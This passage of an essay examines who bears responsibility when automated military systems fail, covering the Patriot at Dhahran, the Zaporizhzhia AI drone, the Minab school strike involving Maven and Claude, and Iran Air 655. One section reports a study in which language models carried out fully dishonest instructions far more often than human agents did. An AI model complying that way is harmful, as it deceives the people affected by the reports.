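| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system loses a Scud once its range gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far and the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. Switching the system off and on again, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

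The Army had two weeks' notice of the fault. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their own Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would cause a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. The office could have worked this out from the Israeli figure, since a gate that shifts 20 per cent in eight hours will shift 50 per cent in 20 hours. GAO found that the officials never used the data for this purpose.

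The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. The dates can both be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

The programmers could have calculated the rounding error exactly, but tolerating it was reasonable for the system the Army had requested. The Army wanted a mobile system to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. After four hours, the error against such an aircraft is about nine metres, which was acceptable on a computer designed in the 1970s. The programmers should still have given later users a written limit, stating the number of hours and the target speed for which the calculation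 was accurate enough.

More of the responsibility lies with the project office. By February 1991 the Army was using Patriots against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound, generally from fixed positions. The office had a measurement of the fault and understood its cause well. Its officials told GAO that they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. They could have checked this by asking the crews. They corrected the software within five days, and wartime transport caused most of the delay after that. But they could have sent crews a message to restart every eight hours without waiting for transport.

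The crew deserves little blame for keeping its defences on during a missile campaign, when the only warning it might have seen contained no number. The commanders who refused the recorders had an understandable reason, but their decision left the office dependent on Israeli data. The battery might have missed the Scud even with a correct clock, but the fault was still serious because it took away the soldiers' chance of being protected.

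The Army ran an endurance test after the attack, but a one-day test beforehand would have exposed the problem. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that such gaps were common in defence projects, which repeatedly suffered from vague requirements and flawed tests. Some of those tests never tried the whole system together.

### Many hands

Dividing blame in this way is an answer to the problem of many hands, which also arose with the Therac-25. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He would look at what each official caused and whether they acted voluntarily, and then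 judge their excuses.

A crew member at Dhahran could reasonably say they didn't know the system would fail after 20 hours, but that excuse is weak for an official in Huntsville who had the Israeli data.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Dhahran looks like fragmented responsibility, since one group was responsible for an undocumented limit and another for a useless warning. The two situations may look the same to a soldier's parents, because each person they question will admit only to something much less serious than causing a death.

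Many hands is also one of four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. The others are using the computer as a scapegoat, treating "bugs" as inevitable, and what she calls ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, explain that many hands makes it hard to see who caused the harm, while talk of bugs makes it hard to see that anyone was at fault. Under ownership without liability, a software company keeps the rights to its product but uses the licence terms to refuse responsibility for what the product does, even when the fault is obvious.

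Large programs always contain bugs, but that doesn't mean a particular bug was unavoidable. Companies that sell trained models can make the same bad argument by publishing an error rate and saying that every model makes mistakes.

Cooper and colleagues also note that a company officer or a government buyer may have to answer for a harm they didn't directly cause, because of their position or their ability to explain what happened. This is a sensible way to deal with the problem of many hands.

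### Engineers who see one part

Programmers have built large systems out of modules since the 1970s. Each module hides its inner workings so that people can use it without understanding them. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) studied how this affects engineers' sense of responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who work on AI, mostly for about an hour each. The participants lived on four continents and included employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals, four university researchers, and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one identified as men.

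The researchers found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals. A sample recruited this way can show how some engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. Only a few of the participants quoted describe military work, and the interviews took place before armed forces began adopting large language models widely.

Participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that preventing it was a job for someone outside their own team. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had written it, and he thought the client was ultimately responsible for biased translations.

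Working closer to users didn't necessarily make developers more concerned about how their software would be used. A technical lead at a firm that builds virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the customers. A researcher working for the military worried more about measurable bias inside weapon software than about how customers would decide whom to aim at.

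Engineers can be responsible without feeling responsible. In a summary of their study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers argue that dividing work into modules leaves people without the knowledge they would need to feel responsible. This gives an individual engineer a better excuse but makes it harder to excuse the managers. If the engineer who trained the launcher classifier never heard about farmland, an inquiry should ask who arranged the work so that nobody would mention it.

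The excuse also assumes that the modules are separate. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues say in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains are less modular than conventional ones. In the valley, the annotation manager's rule about tarpaulins affected the classifier's output, which the targeting platform displayed as a red symbol on an officer's screen.

Some participants had more control than they might have claimed. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. A determined customer could still make that change, but with more effort. Another engineer watched training videos of garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts, and her team then gave the project so little priority that the client left.

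Widder and Nafus suggest several remedies, from modest to radical. Each company could add what it knows to a document passed along with the model. Customers could ask harder questions and write the answers into contracts. Or developers could stop building general-purpose parts and work closely with the people their software affects. Armies could adopt the contractual remedy now by refusing to pay an integrator until it discloses what terrain the training images show. The radical remedy would be hard to apply in war, because the people affected include civilians on the other side, who can't take part in the design.

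### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, struck a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that human operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then chosen what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

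The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Reporters saw the debris of two similar drones that had not exploded, and photographed a small computer inside each. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin module. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts say that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They also say that the module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures stored on it and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

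A missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone without one could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The computer proves little by itself either, because a drone can also use one to navigate by landmarks. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists navigation without GPS and locking on to a target among the tasks that suit machine learning on drones, and says such drones generally still needed an operator to identify the target. The code would show whether software chose the target, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Their conclusion is plausible, but it comes from one side in the war.

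If they are right, before launch people chose the petrol station, loaded the pictures that kept the drone on course, selected the types of object it would look for and programmed it to strike them. They also sent it without a radio link, so nobody could call it back. The software only had to pick an object of the right type and steer towards it. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

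The drone never reached the propane tanks because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to manoeuvre round a building near the petrol station. These people therefore seem to have died because the drone steered badly, not because it mistook them for something else. Its programmers probably couldn't have predicted that it would hit that wall, but they could easily have predicted that an experimental flying bomb would sometimes hit buildings in a city. If it had worked perfectly, it would have blown up the tanks at a place where people buy fuel.

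This case differs from that of Matthias's Mars vehicle, whose programmers did everything right. According to the Ukrainian account, someone trained a weapon to recognise propane tanks and someone sent it to a petrol station, and both could see the danger to civilians. The press accounts name neither the programmers nor their employer. This case lacks a body that can identify these people and hold them accountable.

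Nvidia, by contrast, had no say in what the drone looked for, although it contributed causally to the deaths if its module was on board. The company says that the module is a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, that it doesn't sell the module in Russia, and that resellers make it widely available. But investigators have found the modules in several types of Russian weapon. The Insider reports one in a cruise missile, with markings that dated the module to March 2025, well after export restrictions began. Nvidia can still say that it can't trace each module, but it can now foresee that some will end up in Russian weapons.

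People in Zaporizhzhia have begun putting plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' software. Weapon developers should expect such countermeasures, since an enemy has reason to make the battlefield look unlike the training data. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told reporters that the Russians were looking for errors and would correct them.

### Weapons that keep learning

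People make those corrections between flights. A continual-learning system would make them itself, updating from new data while in use. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that this undermines certification, which establishes only that a system met certain requirements under certain conditions at a certain time. An enemy could also deliberately feed the system misleading data. Areej accepts that the Zaporizhzhia drone was not a continual-learning weapon and gives no example of one adapting in battle, so the argument is about a likely problem rather than an observed one.

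It might arise with the launcher classifier. Suppose the developer sets the program to train on its users' decisions, treating every alert an officer approves as a confirmed launcher. In the valley it raises 179 alerts, 160 of them for lorries. If hurried officers approve them all, the program will train on 160 pictures of lorries labelled "launcher" and will classify similar lorries as launchers with more confidence. The developer could have foreseen that approvals given in eleven seconds would be unreliable training data, even though no test before delivery could have revealed which lorries the program would flag a month later.

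The developer should answer for how the system learns, including which data it learns from and how far it may change. The ministry should answer for letting altered versions into service without testing them, and a commander for continuing to use a system after it starts behaving oddly. Areej recommends clear limits on where and when such systems may operate, constant monitoring and a reliable way to switch them off. Developers should also save every version. Otherwise, the version that recommended a strike may be overwritten before a board of inquiry can find out what it had learned.

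Even with those precautions, a system might learn something harmful that no reasonable check would have caught. Whoever decided that the benefits of learning in the field were worth the risk would still have to defend that decision, and could do so only if they had estimated the risk beforehand.

The safest rule would be to let the system collect data in the field but not let a new version guide a weapon until it has passed the original tests and some new ones. Retesting takes time, and people can be killed while they wait for a fix. The Patriot's corrected software took ten days to get from release to Dhahran, and a longer retest would have added to that. If an army wants to skip the retest in an emergency, a named officer should make that decision and keep the last version that passed, in case the new one is worse.

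## Blaming the algorithm

After the strike on the pipe lorry, the ministry might announce that "the algorithm misidentified the vehicle". That would be true, but critics say such statements protect the people who ought to answer for the deaths. An algorithm, they argue, can't explain itself to an inquiry, compensate a family or go to prison, and its output depends on human choices, such as the annotation manager's rule about tarpaulins and the product lead's threshold of 0.80. Once the ministry blames the algorithm, people feel they have an answer and stop asking before they learn who made those choices. As a result, the annotation manager, the product lead and the official who bought the platform all avoid being held accountable.

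Matthias and Sparrow thought an investigator might find nobody who deserved blame. These critics think an investigation would find several such people if anyone completed it. They could add that the idea of a responsibility gap is convenient for a developer facing an inquiry.

### Hamlets, bank clerks and teachers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early version of the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that large organisations had come to depend on programs that nobody understood any longer, so nobody could say what criteria a decision was based on.

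Two of Weizenbaum's examples come from the Vietnam War. In one, officers who had no idea how their computers worked relied on them to determine which hamlets to bomb and which areas held enough Viet Cong to count as free-fire zones, where American forces could shoot at anyone. The other is the bombing of Cambodia, which President Nixon kept secret from Congress. Someone rigged the Pentagon's computers to turn true strike reports from the field into false ones, and senior officials who saw the false reports believed them because they came from a computer. Weizenbaum quotes Admiral Thomas Moorer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretting that the military had become "slaves" to its computers.

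Moorer's complaint is a plain evasion in the Cambodian case, since somebody decided to lie and somebody changed the program to do it. The hamlet case is harder because Weizenbaum says that such systems have, in effect, no authors. This seems to undermine the critics' second step, because investigators can't trace an output to human choices if nobody remembers what the choices were. But officers still chose to bomb based on a program they didn't understand, and they could have refused. People also supplied the data. In the Hamlet Evaluation System, the best-known American program for rating hamlets, US advisers regularly filled in forms about security in their districts and a computer turned the answers into grades, so an adviser who guessed could make a hamlet look hostile.

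Weizenbaum criticized his own profession just as harshly. Programmers could tell themselves that the technology was coming whatever they did, and he called this belief in inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Developers can make this excuse while they are building a system, years before it causes any deaths.

Nissenbaum lists the computer as scapegoat among four barriers to accountability. She begins with everyday cases in which a bank clerk explaining an error, a ticket agent who has lost a booking, and a student with a late essay each blame the computer. She thinks the excuse is persuasive partly because it is often half true. Computers have taken over work that people used to do, so when something goes wrong we look to whatever now does the job, and it usually did play some part. People who have found one cause, though, tend to underrate the others. The bank clerk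 may be blameless, but someone at the bank decided to run the program without testing it, and the customer never hears about that person.

A clerk who blames the algorithm hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes a case in which the speaker has done something wrong. It says people launder their agency when they use a technology or process to take some action and then let it stop others from demanding an account of the bad results. The term is an analogy to money laundering, in which a criminal passes cash through a legitimate business to hide its source.

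Rubel and colleagues discuss the case of a school district in Houston, Texas, that rated teachers with a private company's statistical model, which estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test scores. The company kept its formula secret, so a teacher with a bad score couldn't check it. Delegating the calculation was not wrong in itself, but the district had a duty to treat its staff fairly, and it could not meet that duty by citing a score that nobody in the district could explain.

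By the same test, the ministry would be explaining what happened in the valley if it said, "The algorithm misidentified the vehicle, and here is the official who approved it for use over farmland." If it blamed only the algorithm and refused further questions because the software is proprietary, it would be laundering its agency. A single press statement rarely proves laundering, because that depends on how the speaker responds to further questions.

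### When the software is at fault

The critics' first step, that an algorithm can't be held accountable, is true but proves very little. Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, makes this objection in *AI weapons are dangerous in war. But saying they can't be held accountable misses the point* (The Conversation, 2025). No object can be held accountable. Landmines and rifles can't be, yet nobody concludes that no one is accountable for deaths from rifles. If AI is special, it must be for another reason, such as how hard it is to trace the human choices behind it. Assaad's objection works against politicians who treat the machine's lack of accountability as the whole problem. It doesn't refute the critics, who need the first step only to show that blaming the algorithm holds no one accountable.

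A more serious problem is that the software is sometimes to blame. GAO attributed the Patriot's failure at Dhahran to a rounding error, and that finding didn't protect anyone, because it led the auditors to the project office. Investigators need to say what a program did before they can ask who let it do that, so a rule against blaming software would make their work harder.

Refusing to blame the algorithm might also hurt innocent people. The British Post Office insisted for years that Horizon, its branch accounting system, was reliable, although it had bugs. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the branch manager's dishonesty or incompetence, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on the system's figures. The Post Office protected itself by refusing to blame the computer, and the people it accused would have been much better off if someone had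 blamed the computer instead.

So the argument depends on its third step, that people stop asking questions once they hear that a computer was to blame. This is a claim about how people behave, so philosophers can't settle it by analysing the word "responsible". It can be true of a bored bank customer and false of an air-crash investigator.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

People shifted blame by delegating decisions to each other long before they had computers. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) showed that this works, using a game for four players. The first player could split some money fairly, with five points each, or unfairly, with nine points each for the first two players and one each for the other two, or could let the second player choose the split. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay to punish anyone. When the first player delegated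 and the second chose the unfair split, the players who received one point mostly punished the second player, although the first had good reason to expect that result.

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), people who delegated to a machine escaped punishment for a harmful outcome more easily than people who delegated to another person. This is the best direct evidence for the critics. It also suggests that some punishment may disappear when the delegate is a machine, because a machine has no money to lose and so can't absorb punishment meant for the person who delegated, as a human delegate can.

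In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's, about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. People who blame a machine may therefore blame the commander less.

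Three earlier surveys, reported in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019), complicate this. Participants read about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching it would risk a child's life, while calling it off would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, the decision fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Some participants thought it made no sense to judge a machine morally, and while 72 per cent were comfortable judging the AI, only 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. Among participants who were comfortable judging the agent, more than 80 per cent said it should launch the strike, whichever kind of agent it was.

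Survey respondents blamed a human pilot less for launching a strike than for cancelling it, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike. They didn't make the same allowance for machines. The surveys measured blame only for the agent that made the decision, not for its superiors, so they don't show whether a general could escape blame by using a machine.

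The experiments so far concern blame after the event, but delegation may also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw the roll of a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they could set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent asked for honest reports.

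The dial lets people get the lie without asking for it. The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Participants did not always ask the models for more cheating than they asked of people, but the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, which human agents often refused. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

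These findings apply only partly to armed forces. A commander who asks for as many targets as possible by dawn is setting something like the dial, and never has to ask for weak ones. I expect the effect of vague goals to carry over fairly well, because it needs only an incentive and an instruction vague enough to let the person who gave it deny responsibility. The results about punishment carry over less well. In the laboratory, the players are strangers with small sums at stake, and whoever punishes knows exactly who delegated what. After a real strike, outsiders often don't know this, which should make evading blame easier. But superiors inside an army have records of who gave the order and rules about who answers for it, which should make evading blame harder. A targeting officer also can't usually choose between a machine and a colleague.

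### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing mostly children. Reported death tolls differ. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 dead, The Washington Post (2026) reported at least 175, and Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later put the number at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

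The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite pictures analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, and Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said that outdated targeting data might be the reason. According to Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Three sources told CNN that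 senior officers had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That failure did not require AI, and it would have been the same if the planners had worked with paper maps.

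AI became part of the discussion because US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using the Maven Smart System. This Palantir platform combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff identify and rank targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. That doesn't show that the software identified the site as a target through its own analysis. If the database listed the school as a military facility, the software could have recommended it simply by repeating that mistake.

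The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less clear. Military Times describes it as ranking targets inside Maven and drafting legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times says that it does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says that Claude did not draw up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that it apparently played no decisive part. These accounts mostly describe what Claude does in general, and no public evidence shows whether it ever processed the record for this site.

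Suspicion fell on AI early. Futurism asked the Pentagon, which would neither confirm nor deny that AI had any role in the bombing. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports former military officials' objection that the base had probably been on a list of targets that people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. They thought AI might have prevented the disaster, since comparing old and new satellite pictures, or searching the web, would have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly aimed at coordinates someone had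 supplied. He had no inside knowledge, and he sells semi-autonomous drones, but what has come out since mostly fits his guess.

However, blaming "humans, not AI" can be as unhelpful for establishing responsibility as saying "the algorithm did it". The humans in Albergotti's article are the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Blaming all of them doesn't identify anyone in particular, and it leaves out whoever decided that the analyst's system and the targeting database would not share information.

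By September the reported explanation had changed again. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on officials involved in the inquiry, that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also cited cuts to civilian-protection staff and the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. Erfan's (2026) newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* listed most of these causes accurately, but its headline mentioned only AI and attributed that conclusion to the Pentagon, which had published no such finding.

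Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable as far as the database goes, because the military kept the records. The second depends on what Palantir had told its users. If its trainers or sales staff had said that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, the company would share the blame for the staff's mistake. If the contract left that job to analysts and the manuals said so clearly, most of the blame would lie with the commanders who let their staff assume otherwise. If nobody had told the staff either way, Palantir should still have foreseen the assumption, since people expect a system that gathers all the intelligence to flag conflicts in it.

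A source told Bloomberg that Palantir built tools after the attack to review the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it isn't an admission of fault. It is fair to ask whether anyone requested one before the war and, if so, who turned it down.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a June interview whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He called the strike terrible, but said the military's use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, which rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't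 know how the model was used can't know whether that principle was obeyed. Amodei did add in the interview that his answer might depend on classified knowledge he lacked, and that he only thought the principle had been followed, but the objection still applies to his unqualified statement.

Even if a human did make the final decision, we would still know little about what Claude contributed or who was to blame. Chang pointed out that a web search would have found the school, and asked whether Claude should have spotted it. Amodei returned to the principle that humans make the decisions. He also compared Claude to Microsoft Excel, which the government uses for many kinds of work without Microsoft approving each operation. The comparison is fair when the question is who should choose military operations. It is less helpful when the question is design, because Military Times says Claude supplies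 judgements about which targets matter most, and a spreadsheet's maker does not supply those.

The military has given much the same answer as Anthropic. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helps staff get through vast amounts of information while humans keep the final authority over what to attack. His public insistence on human control doesn't fit well with the critics' argument, which would lead them to expect the military to blame its software. The people most eager to blame AI were outsiders, many of whom wanted the Pentagon and its suppliers to answer for the deaths. They also raised questions about people's role, as the House Democrats did when they asked about human checking in the same letter.

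The argument is stronger against the word "overreliance". Staff relied on Maven under conditions that other people had set, and the word makes their reliance sound like the cause. Someone ordered the pace of the assault, someone cut the civilian-protection staff, and someone approved Maven for use without making sure that its users knew what it would not check. An inquiry that looked no further than overreliance on AI would miss all of these people.

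Secrecy has protected these people from accountability more than any talk of algorithms has. The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026), yet more than 120 days later the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and later said nobody had done it "on purpose". The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a limit on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report, according to Amnesty International USA. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the school report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

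The UN mission has at least said publicly that it found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though its report is not binding. The retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Nobody has said publicly who that person was, or whether anything on their screen could have alerted them to the analyst's 2019 note.

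## Blaming the operator for the design

If investigators name the person who approved the Minab strike, the public may stop asking questions because it has someone to blame. But that person may have had little control over the system that proposed the target. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

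After the strike on the pipe lorry, the ministry could announce that the targeting officer approved it in eleven seconds. That would be as true as saying that the algorithm misidentified the vehicle, and it would leave out the same people, including the interface designer who removed the score. Unlike the algorithm, though, the officer can be punished and may face a court martial. Elish thinks operators can end up with the blame without anyone planning it, because of how organisations divide up roles and how reporters cover the first days of a disaster.

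One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

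Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a basic mistake, but she objects that the rules left nobody else to blame. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counted as working correctly as long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover went badly, only the pilot could be at fault.

Operators are not always blamed. After the Therac-25 accidents, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already spent months on the causes before the story became widely known. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when a disaster becomes public immediately and the screen showed a clue that looks obvious in hindsight.

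### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Iranian military aircraft used the same airport. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

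The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded what its sensors detected and many of the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared these recordings with the crew's accounts (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

| | Aegis recordings | What the crew reported |
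|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude near launch | over 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | about 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | inside its civil air corridor | moving into an attack position |

The mistake about the transponder probably came from a setting. An operator querying an aircraft had to set the distance from which the equipment would accept a reply. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the distance setting did not follow the plane. He had to adjust it by hand and did not do so for almost 90 seconds. Weather conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so he may have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. Aegis never attached that reply to the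 airliner's track, but his readout showed it. Another operator then labelled the airliner "F-14" on one of the large screens.

Those screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on the operators' own consoles. The most visible display in the room therefore showed the crew's mistake, while anyone who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to look down and compare successive readings.

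About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. Witnesses said he was yelling by the end. Fogarty could not fully explain these reports. The petty officer may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude. Navy medical experts thought stress had led him to fit the evidence to an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". The figure of 7,800 feet does appear in the recordings, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

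The wrong speed also has a possible source in a reused track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using. A British warship soon used 4474 for a military aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. This may be a coincidence, and Fogarty found no point at which two aircraft shared the airliner's number.

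The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him. He passed on the false reports without checking, and later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He was also handling the ship's radio reports to headquarters, a job the captain had added to the post. His mistake was trusting the machine too little. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

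When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the sailors who misread the radar data, not on Aegis. But the final inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody faced discipline. The crew were blamed publicly but not formally punished, so this is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone.

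The inquiry judged the design too leniently. Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", but this does not show that the design suited the task. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last of the false altitude reports may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the reports were unlikely to have changed the result, but he still recommended improving the displays, including by showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A designer could have foreseen that a captain would want to know this. Relatives of the dead also alleged design defects in the lawsuit that became the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

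Blaming careless sailors overlooks the regional command as well as the designers. The command's standing instructions required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was a suspect before anyone had read its transponder. Crist ordered a correction afterwards.

Men aboard the Sides, a less advanced American frigate about 18 miles away, correctly saw that the aircraft was climbing, and some recognised it as a regular commercial flight. Their captain judged it harmless, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship. He was also not in a gun battle, as the Vincennes was. When reports of this reached the press, Pentagon officials stressed that the Vincennes had the more accurate radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. The Vincennes did have the more accurate radar, and that radar showed the correct altitude.

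### The Patriots in 2003

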